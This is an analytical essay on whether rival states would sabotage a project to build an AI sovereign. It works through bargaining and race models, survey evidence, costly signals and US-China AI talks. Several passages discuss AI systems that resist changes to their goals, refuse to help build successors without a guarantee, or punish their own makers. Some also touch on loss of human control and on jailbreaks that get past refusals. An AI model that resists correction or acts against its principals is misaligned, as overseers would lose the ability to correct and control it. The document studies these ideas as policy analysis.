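Many arguments for sabotage leave out what the rival's AI would value. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to fear a superintelligence even if its makers control it completely, and *The Manhattan Trap* assumes that states put survival first. On these assumptions, u is already near its minimum before anyone gives the AI values, so making it a sovereign cannot lower u much further.

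Rivals may also expect an obedient system to bring permanent domination. *The Manhattan Trap*, by Katzke and Futerman, cites a 2024 essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that a coalition of democracies use AI, with people still in charge of it, to achieve "robust military superiority". He wrote that this could lead to an "eternal 1991", referring to the year the Soviet Union collapsed and left the United States without an equal. Katzke and Futerman think such language gives the Chinese and Russian governments good reason to fear for their security, and that these governments might risk a limited attack if they thought the war would stay limited.

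Outsiders would also find it hard to learn which values a system had. They might read a published description but doubt that the developers had followed it, or steal a copy of the model but be unable to interpret it. A rival state would therefore have to average over the possibilities. Suppose it thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the values are acceptable, with u at 0.6, and a 30 per cent chance that they are hostile, with u at −1, which gives an average of 0.12. If the outcome is permanent (δ = 0.99), waiting is worth about 0.13 and a fight with light losses is worth 0.4, so the state attacks. It attacks even if the leader has in fact chosen acceptable values, because the system's real values can affect the decision only if the rival has some way to find out what they are.

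How much a state loses by losing depends on what it wants. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished between wants that a modest amount of resources can satisfy and wants for which more is always better. If the outcome is again permanent, a state with an even chance of winning everything in a fight that does little damage (c = 0.1) does better by waiting if u is above about 0.39. If every extra star is worth as much to it as the last, it needs about 39 per cent of all resources to reach that level. If value grows only with the square root of resources, 16 per cent is enough. If a thousandth of the total would satisfy it completely, with value rising steadily until then, it needs only about one part in 2,500. An intelligence explosion might open up so many resources that a sovereign could give most people everything they wanted from a tiny fraction of them. That would not satisfy people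 who want to rule, or who cannot bear what happens in the rest of the galaxy.

Permanence can even make sabotage less attractive, because most sabotage only delays a project. If a rival expects to suffer fifty years of domination that will end on a known date, a two-year delay spares it 4 per cent of the harm. A two-year delay to a permanent outcome spares it almost nothing unless something else changes in those two years. Let q be the chance that the delay leads to a different final result, in which the attacker gets p. If only the permanent outcome counts, sabotage is worthwhile when

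q(p − u) > c

With p = 0.5, c = 0.1 and u = 0, q has to be above 20 per cent. If the values are hostile and u is −1, q only has to be above about 7 per cent. A state that could use the time gained to finish its own project or negotiate a share in the leader's would have a strong motive to attack. A state so far behind that it expected to be in the same position two years later would have little reason to attack, however much it disliked the sovereign's values.

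### Enmity in a model of AI races

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) includes dislike of a rival's success in a mathematical model. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

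Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its *enmity* towards the others. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, so it has nothing to lose by cutting safety to get ahead. The table shows the risk of disaster, calculated from the model's formulas, for two teams whose capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

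| Enmity (e) | Neither team knows any capabilities | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0% | 47% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.75 | 33% | 62% | 56% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |

Higher enmity never lowers the risk, whatever the teams know. More competitors can also cancel the benefit of lower enmity. With enmity (e) at 0.5 and no information, the risk is zero for two teams but 60 per cent for five. Better information raises the risk compared with complete ignorance, because a team that knows how it compares with its rival can see when taking risks would help it.

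The model is about cutting safety and doesn't include sabotage, so a team can affect its rivals only by finishing before them. The model also doesn't specify the source of enmity, which could be, for example, fear of the values a rival would load into its AI, or wounded pride.

If the model allowed sabotage, enmity would make it more attractive. Suppose a trailing team can stop a leader that is certain to succeed, after which each has an even chance of building a safe AI. Letting the leader finish is worth 1 − e to the trailing team, and stopping it is worth 1 − e/2, before any losses from the sabotage itself. The trailing team therefore gains e/2 by sabotage and would accept any loss below that. At e = 0.5 the limit is a quarter of the value of its own success, and at e = 1 it is half. This extension is not in *Racing to the Precipice*, but it agrees with the bargaining model, in which 1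 − e corresponds to u.

Armstrong and colleagues left out enmity above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's success. A u of −1 corresponds to an enmity of 2, so the most hostile cases in the bargaining model lie outside the range they studied. In these cases, a team might have a reason for a more dangerous kind of sabotage, which makes a rival's system less safe without stopping it. A team with an enmity below 1 has no reason to do this, since a disaster would be worse for it than the rival's success. Few governments are likely to hate a rival enough to prefer a disaster while also understanding that it would kill their own people.

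### Do people care who is building the weapon?

Nobody has observed a state deciding whether to attack an AI sovereign. Survey experiments about nuclear weapons are more relevant than most other evidence because researchers can change what respondents believe about a country while keeping its capabilities the same.

In *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace*, Tomz and Weeks (2013) surveyed 762 adults in Britain and 1,273 in the United States. Respondents read about a country that was developing nuclear weapons and would soon have its first bomb. Its motives were unclear, and it had refused all requests to stop. A randomly chosen group read that the country was a democracy, and the rest read that it was not. Other details, such as whether it was an ally, also varied at random. Respondents then said whether their own country should attack its nuclear sites.

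When the country was a democracy, support for a strike fell from roughly a third to a fifth of the British sample (about 13 percentage points) and from just over half to about two-fifths of the American one (about 11 points). Democracy reduced support mainly by making the country seem less threatening and an attack on it seem less moral. Expectations about the losses from a strike or its chance of success had little effect.

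The experiment suggests that people are more willing to accept a preventive attack if they distrust the government that would own the weapon. That fits the historical data on nuclear programmes, which show that states were more likely to attack or consider attacking a programme if the state running it was highly autocratic. But two-fifths of the Americans in the experiment would have bombed a democracy, so for many people the weapon alone was enough to justify an attack.

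In *Separate but Unequal*, Rathbun, Parker and Pomeroy challenged the finding, arguing that Americans assume a democracy is mostly white and that race explains most of the reluctance to attack. Tomz and Weeks re-analysed their data in *Race, Democracy, and Public Support for War* (2025). Democracy lowered support for a strike by 0.31 points on the survey's scale when the country's description did not mention race and by 0.25 points when it did, a difference that could easily be chance. Respondents were also not significantly more willing to attack a country described as mostly non-white. In an older survey, only 16 per cent of respondents thought a democracy was likely to be majority white, compared with 6 per cent for a non-democracy. In a larger second sample, democracy seemed to matter somewhat less when the country was described as non-white, but the difference was just short of statistical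 significance.

The effect of democracy extends beyond Britain and the United States. A replication in early 2023 surveyed about 3,000 people in each of seven democracies and found the same pattern overall, at around half the original strength. India was the exception, with an estimated effect of almost zero. Indians may not find the word "democracy" reassuring because they have long experience of conflict with Pakistan, which has been a democracy for parts of its history.

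The evidence from China is mixed. *Authoritarian Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* reports a large experiment in which the Chinese public was as reluctant as Western publics to use force against democracies. In another experiment, conducted in China and Brazil, Chinese respondents no longer seemed to distinguish democracies from non-democracies once the researchers accounted for whether the United Nations had approved the use of force. In both countries, UN approval mattered more than whether the target was a democracy.

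These results support one step in the argument about AI, that beliefs about an opponent's character affect support for an attack even when its capabilities stay the same. They do not test the effect of permanent values, because a democracy can elect a different government and an autocracy may fall. The questions were also about air strikes, which a public would hear about, whereas intelligence services could sabotage a training run without asking voters. An American may feel safer knowing that a democracy controls a weapon, but it does not follow that a Chinese official would feel safer with an AI that permanently held American values.

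### Ideological distance between governments

Evidence about leaders is more relevant to secret decisions than evidence about the public. Haas (2005) used historical case studies in *The Ideological Origins of Great Power Politics, 1789-1989* to argue that leaders see other states as more threatening the further apart their ideologies are. The degree of difference matters more than the content of either ideology. Leaders who share an ideology tend to expect support from one another, while those with opposed ideologies expect conflict, misread each other's signals, and fear that the other side's ideas will encourage opponents at home. For example, as Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms brought the Soviet Union ideologically closer to the West at the end of the Cold War, Western leaders came to see it as less dangerous, although it still had thousands of nuclear weapons.

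Applied to AI, this suggests that Washington and Beijing would each expect the other's sovereign to have bad values, even if neither could inspect them. It also suggests that a state's plan to make its ideals permanent would alarm an ally with similar ideals less than an adversary, which weakens the argument that exclusion gives everyone the same motive. Both points are inferences, because the cases end in 1989 and concern governments that could change course. Fixing values might increase the effect of ideological distance by removing any hope that the two sides would grow closer. Gorbachev could begin his reforms because the Soviet Union's founders could not make its policies permanent in 1917.

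Ideological enemies can still cooperate in some ways. Haas (2021) argues in *When Do Ideological Enemies Ally?* that whether they ally against a shared military threat depends on the nature of their ideological differences and on how vulnerable each regime is to ideological change at home. Britain and France negotiated with the Soviet Union in 1939 over a pact against Germany, but the talks failed, and in August the Soviet government signed a pact with Hitler instead. A superintelligence that nobody controlled would threaten both Washington and Beijing, so they might cooperate to stop it while still fearing each other's values. But a government that felt insecure at home might find even this too risky.

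## Could the leader reassure its rivals instead?

A leader that fears sabotage could try to convince its rivals that they would be safe even if its project succeeded. Patell and Guest's *Demonstrating Restraint* (February 2026) examines how the United States might do this. They use "restraint" to mean a state credibly showing that it would not use powerful AI to threaten its rivals' survival, even if it easily could. This does not require the state to stop its project or share its lead.

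They think restraint serves American interests. A preventive war with China would do the United States enormous harm even if it won, and it would avoid that war by giving up only the ability to destroy other countries. It sometimes made a similar choice during the Cold War, designing its nuclear forces to keep the peace stable rather than to win a nuclear war.

### Why rivals might not believe a promise

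The commitment problem behind preventive war takes an extreme form here, which Patell and Guest call the "power shift". A promise that binds a state today may not bind it once it is far stronger. Suppose the United States deposits $300 billion, about 1 per cent of its $30 trillion economy, as a guarantee of good behaviour. If AI then makes the economy a hundred times larger, the deposit is worth 0.01 per cent of it, and losing it would hardly matter. Good behaviour today is also weak evidence of how a state will behave later, because other countries can still resist it now.

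A state's aims may also change, a possibility called "type shift", and this makes its promises even harder to believe. Rivals may even expect those aims to become more aggressive as the state nears dominance. No official has ever held that much power, so none has a record of using it well.

### Four kinds of costly signal

An aggressive government can make the same peaceful speeches as a restrained one. Scholars of international relations therefore study costly signals, which a state sends by accepting some expense or risk. They distinguish four kinds.

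A state *ties its hands* by ensuring that it would suffer for breaking a promise. A president might publicly vow to use powerful AI only in ways that respect other countries' sovereignty, so that voters and allies could punish a breach. But American voters might forgive a broken promise to an adversary, especially if they gained from it, and foreign governments could do little to punish a country that no longer needed them.

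*Sunk costs* are expenses that a state pays immediately and never gets back, such as the cost of mobilising troops in a crisis. *Instalment costs* are expenses that it must pay later, whatever it does, such as the upkeep of a military base in an ally's territory.

*Reducible costs* are expenses that a state pays at the start and can partly recover by acting as it signalled. A government that builds bomb shelters shows that it is ready to fight, and if it does, the lives saved offset some of the expense. To signal restraint, a state has to pay an expense that it can recover by staying peaceful, such as a deposit returned only if it leaves its rivals alone.

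The table shows what a signal of size m costs a leader that the rival does not attack.

| Signal | Leader keeps its promise | Leader breaks its promise | Can it restrain an aggressive leader? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | 0 | m | Yes, if m is large enough |
| Sunk costs | m | m | No |
| Instalment costs | m | m | No |
| Reducible costs | 0, after the refund | m | Yes, if m is large enough |

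The appendices to *Demonstrating Restraint* derive these results from a game. The leader knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, but its rival does not. After seeing the leader's signal, the rival either attacks or waits. If it attacks, each side loses c. If it waits, the leader obtains a decisive strategic advantage and chooses whether to use it against the rival. An aggressive leader gains V_D from using it and a restrained one gains nothing, while the rival loses V_B, which is larger than c. Peace is worth zero to both sides.

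If c is 20 and V_D and V_B are both 100, a restrained leader would pay a sunk cost of up to 20 to prevent an attack, because that is all it would lose in one. An aggressive leader would pay up to 120, because preventing the attack also lets it collect 100 later. An aggressive leader will therefore match any payment a restrained one would make, so the rival can't tell from the payment which type it faces. Splitting the payment into instalments fails for the same reason.

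If the leader instead faces a penalty of at least 100 for breaking its promise, even an aggressive leader has no reason to use its advantage. Both kinds of leader make the promise and keep it, so the rival can safely wait without knowing which kind it faces. A refundable deposit of the same size works equally well.

A signal separates restrained leaders from aggressive ones only if an aggressive leader would rather suffer an attack than send it. With tied hands or a deposit, the penalty must be at least V_D + c, or 120. An aggressive leader must also expect to lose at least 20 by holding its advantage without using it, perhaps because the rival might catch up. If it expected to lose less, it would send the signal anyway and, at worst, keep its word. When both conditions hold, an aggressive leader refuses to make the promise and the rival attacks. Because separation leads to war when the leader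 is aggressive, a leader that wants peace gains more from a penalty that would make even an aggressive leader keep its promise.

Patell and Guest model type shift by supposing that a restrained leader turns aggressive with probability p before it gains the advantage. The rival then waits only if p is at most c/V_B, which is 20 per cent here. They present this as a way for tied hands to fail, but a penalty that already outweighs an aggressive leader's gain would also stop a leader that turned aggressive later. The shift seems to matter only if the rival was relying on the leader's good character, or if the new leaders value domination so much that the old penalty no longer outweighs their gain.

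### Reassuring a rival that is unsure

Partial reassurance can be enough to stop a rival from attacking. The rival may be unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will get one, and whether Americans would use it to destroy other countries. If it gives each of these a 70 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance of all three is about 34 per cent, and with the numbers above it attacks. If American reassurances lower only the last estimate, to 40 per cent, the combined chance falls to just under 20 per cent and the rival waits.

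This is why Patell and Guest are more hopeful about realistic cases than about the hardest one, in which a rival is sure that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and that it wants to exploit it. But the threshold for attacking depends on how much the rival fears losing. If V_B were 1,000 instead of 100, the rival would attack whenever it put the chance above 2 per cent, and partial reassurance would rarely be enough.

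### Removing the option to dominate

A *foreclosure guarantee* makes it difficult or impossible for the leader to dominate its rivals, even if it later wants to. One version ensures that AI systems lack dangerous abilities, such as designing revolutionary weapons. Another ensures that they refuse to use such abilities even when their own government orders them to.

Neither is easy to provide. Dangerous abilities may emerge as AI becomes more capable in general, so developers would have to find and remove them deliberately. Users often get models to do things their developers trained them to refuse, and anyone with access to a model's weights can cheaply train the refusals away.

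The rival would also have to be sure that the United States had no other powerful system. Proving this might require letting foreigners track much of the country's computing hardware. Even an AI that refused all weapons work could invent materials or medical techniques that the armed forces later adapted. A ban broad enough to prevent that could also block much useful research.

The guarantee would also have to survive each new generation if AI systems help to build their successors. Patell and Guest suggest that every system might refuse to help create a successor that lacked it. Developers would then have to make systems that resist changes to some of their goals, although the ability to correct a system's goals is widely considered important for safety. Patell and Guest also warn that the same technique could preserve malicious principles as firmly as respect for sovereignty.

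### What a government could do soon

The United States has already promised to respect other countries' sovereignty, for instance in the UN Charter. Developers could add this principle to their *model specifications*, the documents that define how they want their systems to behave. This would reassure rivals only if they believed that training makes the systems follow the document and that nobody will quietly change it. The government could help by requiring audits, limiting access to any model without the principle, and making changes to the document through a public process.

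Special chips might prevent the AI running on them from having certain abilities, but the chips could take several years to develop. Rivals would have to trust them, and would still worry about what seemingly harmless research might produce.

The president could appoint officials with a record of caring about sovereignty. But foreign governments might not know about that record, or might doubt that the officials would resist the temptations of overwhelming power.

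Patell and Guest also want closer oversight of secret weapons. The US Defense Department protects its most sensitive projects through Special Access Programs, and the defense secretary can restrict reports on some of them to a handful of people in Congress. Barring this practice for weapons derived from AI would make the projects harder to hide. Rivals might also take the ban as a sign that such weapons were on the way.

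Congress could demand a larger role in decisions to attack. Presidents have often used limited force without its prior approval, as in Libya in 2011 and Syria in 2018. A new law would need careful wording to cover AI-run attacks, which might involve no soldiers and be over in hours. A bill introduced in 2014, for example, defined a significant armed conflict partly as a combat operation "involving members of the armed forces" that lasts more than a week. Gaps in the rules on covert action also let a president keep most members of Congress uninformed indefinitely. Even better laws would reassure a rival only if it believed that Congress would object to an attack and that the president would obey.

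Private diplomatic assurances are weak evidence because they are easy to give. Regular talks can still show whether American aims are changing and whether the other side finds the reassurances convincing.

Patell and Guest expect no single measure to be enough but hope that several together might be. The measures may be less independent than they look, because a president with a decisive advantage and a cooperative Congress could replace the officials, rewrite the specifications and retrain the models within a few months.

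### Deposits, shields and automatic penalties

More speculative mechanisms would make a breach damaging or impractical for any president. In an escrow arrangement, a third party holds American assets and keeps or destroys them if the United States attacks. An aggressive government would have to value the assets more than domination, and AI-driven growth could make almost any sum of money trivial. Patell and Guest suggest using assets that AI cannot make more plentiful, perhaps including prized historical artefacts.

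The repayment date also matters, because if the United States were due to recover its deposit in 2040, it could wait until then and attack. One answer is to keep many American AI chips permanently in another country. American companies could use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them after a breach. The host would have to act before American forces captured the chips or disabled its controls.

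*Active shields* are weapons with built-in limits that prevent their use in a first strike. For example, a missile might disable itself when it enters a rival's airspace. Rivals would need proof that nobody could remove the limits, that most American weapons had them, and that the United States was not building replacements without them. Limits based on location are relatively simple, but a weapon that fires only after an enemy attack must also recognise the attack correctly, and each side would have reason to deceive it. The locks on nuclear weapons are only a partial precedent, because they stop individuals from launching without authority but do not restrain the armed forces as a whole.

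*Automatic degradation* would lock or destroy important assets when sensors detected an American first strike. It might cut off power to military data centres. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran used a comparable rule, under which UN sanctions returned after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. The United States would need to be sure that an enemy could not disarm it by faking the trigger. An override would reduce that danger, but it would also let an aggressive president escape the penalty.

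Patell and Guest acknowledge that the United States is very unlikely to give up this much control today, and that it is far from obvious that it should.

### Could fixed values be the promise?

A government cannot stop its successors from changing their minds, but nobody could change the values of a true AI sovereign once they were fixed. Patell and Guest describe something close to this, a chain of systems that preserve a guarantee, but they do not propose using a sovereign to reassure rivals. What follows is an inference from their argument and the bargaining model.

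If a government has a 5 per cent chance each year of abandoning a promise, it has about a 64 per cent chance of abandoning it within twenty years. A sovereign with a permanent ban on conquering other countries would avoid this type shift. It would also avoid the power shift if the ban remained part of what it wanted as it grew stronger. The leader could then credibly promise its rivals u, the share they can expect after losing the race. No ordinary treaty could guarantee that share.

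Fixed values would reassure a rival about the interests they protected and alarm it about the rest. A ban on conquest would ease the fear of being destroyed, but it would not give excluded countries a say in the future of space or digital minds. A broader charter could give them that say if the leader negotiated it with them first.

All this depends on whether the rival can check the values. Suppose the rival has an even chance of winning a fight, the outcome is permanent (δ = 0.99), and its u would be 0.6 under protective values and −1 under hostile ones. If fighting lowers its payoff by 0.1, the rival waits only if it is at least about 87 per cent sure that the values are protective. If fighting lowers its payoff by 0.45, it needs to be only about 65 per cent sure.

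Even 65 per cent confidence is hard to reach, because the rival has to believe four things at once. The system must really hold its published values, understand words such as "sovereignty" as the rival does, and be impossible for the leader to alter. The leader must also have no comparable system hidden elsewhere. If the rival is 90 per cent sure of each claim, and the claims are independent, it is only about 66 per cent sure of them all. That is barely enough even when a fight would do heavy damage, and far too little when the damage would be light.

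Inspections would also have to continue until the system took over, because the leader could retrain it after foreign engineers had approved its values. Constant access would help the engineers detect retraining, but it would also help them copy or sabotage the project. MAIM's inspections have the same problem.

An honest leader could also be wrong about what it is building. Developers cannot yet reliably make AI systems follow a specification, so they might sincerely promise a protective sovereign but build a dangerous one that nobody could correct. A rival that trusted the leader's intentions might therefore worry less about being dominated and more about humans losing control of the AI.

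A ban that expired after twenty years would be a compromise. It might satisfy a rival that expected to catch up by then, and developers could make corrections afterwards. But they could not correct errors in the ban before it expired, and if the rival had not caught up, its old fears would return.

### Making it safer to fall behind

Several other proposals would lower the pressure to attack without making the leader prove what it would do with overwhelming power. Mazarr's "Resilient Equilibrium" strategy includes formal pledges by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI progress. These pledges would restrain potential saboteurs, whereas Patell and Guest want to restrain the leader. Mazarr admits that the two countries do not trust each other enough for pledges alone to solve the problem, but he thinks they could build on the pledges, for instance by cooperating against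 terrorists who might use AI to create biological weapons.

The strategy also calls for better intelligence on rival programmes, enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind and, above all, resilience. Besides protecting data centres, Mazarr wants to prepare all of society for AI-enabled attacks and accidents, partly through stronger cybersecurity and disaster recovery. A country that could withstand a rival's AI would have less to fear from losing the race, which raises u in the bargaining model. But the strategy conflicts with foreclosure guarantees, because if both countries hide and disperse their computing, neither can easily prove that it has no secret system.

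Frelinger and Mueller's Rideout strategy, like Mazarr's, emphasizes resilience. Its goal is to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course development takes, and to keep options open afterwards, rather than to win the race or slow it down. The United States would also develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces as they changed. The strategy could make American leaders less desperate if China pulled ahead. It would do less to calm Chinese leaders unless China could protect itself in a similar way, and they might see new American countermeasures as a threat.

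Lonergan and Jensen use "restraint" differently in *AI and Grand Strategy*, published in January 2026 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. They mean a foreign policy that relies more on diplomacy and trade than on military force. In their view, China's pursuit of AI dominance does not endanger America's existence, because the United States is geographically secure and has nuclear weapons. A Chinese lead would matter only if it became large enough to threaten the American homeland.

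A government that believed this would have little reason to attack Chinese data centres. It might also rely less on export controls and other punitive economic policies, which could make Beijing feel less threatened. But CSIS assumes that nuclear deterrence will continue to work, and deterrence would fail if a country gained a decisive strategic advantage. CSIS's advice is most useful if AI increases national power gradually, and it would not reassure leaders who already expected to lose their deterrent.

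In *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, Manheim (2026) proposes a penalty for any country or company that breaks an agreement on building superintelligence. Governments and companies would publicly agree that violators should lose more than they gained, and the future superintelligence itself would enforce the penalty. If it shared broadly human values and learned of the agreement, perhaps from its training data, it could refuse to reward makers who broke the agreement, or could punish them.

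Suppose the makers gain 100 from breaking the agreement if their system obeys them, and lose 50 if the system enforces the agreement. They are deterred only if they think enforcement is more than two-thirds likely. Manheim recognises that a system loyal only to its makers might ignore the agreement, but argues that building one would be disastrous for the makers because it could not be trusted. A government that wanted an obedient weapon might disagree. The proposal therefore protects rivals least against a system loyal only to its makers, which is the kind they are most likely to fear. Manheim expects only that the proposal would shift incentives "at least marginally".

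### What the United States and China had agreed by December 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026. As the summit ended, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* that it had produced no formal AI agreement. Late that night, the White House announced that the two countries would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence" and would set up a communication channel for incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the announcement does not refer specifically to systems far better than humans.

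ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes closely matching statements from both governments. The Chinese statement uses the term "AI" and schedules the next exchange "in" November, while the American one uses "by" November. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

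These statements commit the two governments to talk and create a channel. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Neither government promised to limit a training run, admit inspectors or refrain from sabotage. A quick call denying sabotage could still help after a suspicious failure at a data centre, if the government receiving the call believed it.

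The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to set minimum guardrails for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without defining it. It also reports that the United States had tightened its restrictions on exporting advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Xi called for cooperation on safety while Trump rejected global regulation of AI.

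Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, gave the most specific account on 20 November. He described an understanding that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). It was unwritten, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side had explained how it would work.

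If both sides kept to this understanding, it would reduce the danger of machines starting a war by themselves. It would do little to ease the fear of domination, because a president could personally order an attack with AI-designed weapons, or a cyberattack on a rival's training run, and still comply. In Patell and Guest's terms it is close to cheap talk, since a private understanding without a text or a penalty is easy to give and to break. Bessent said in the same interview that American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead. The presidents planned to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
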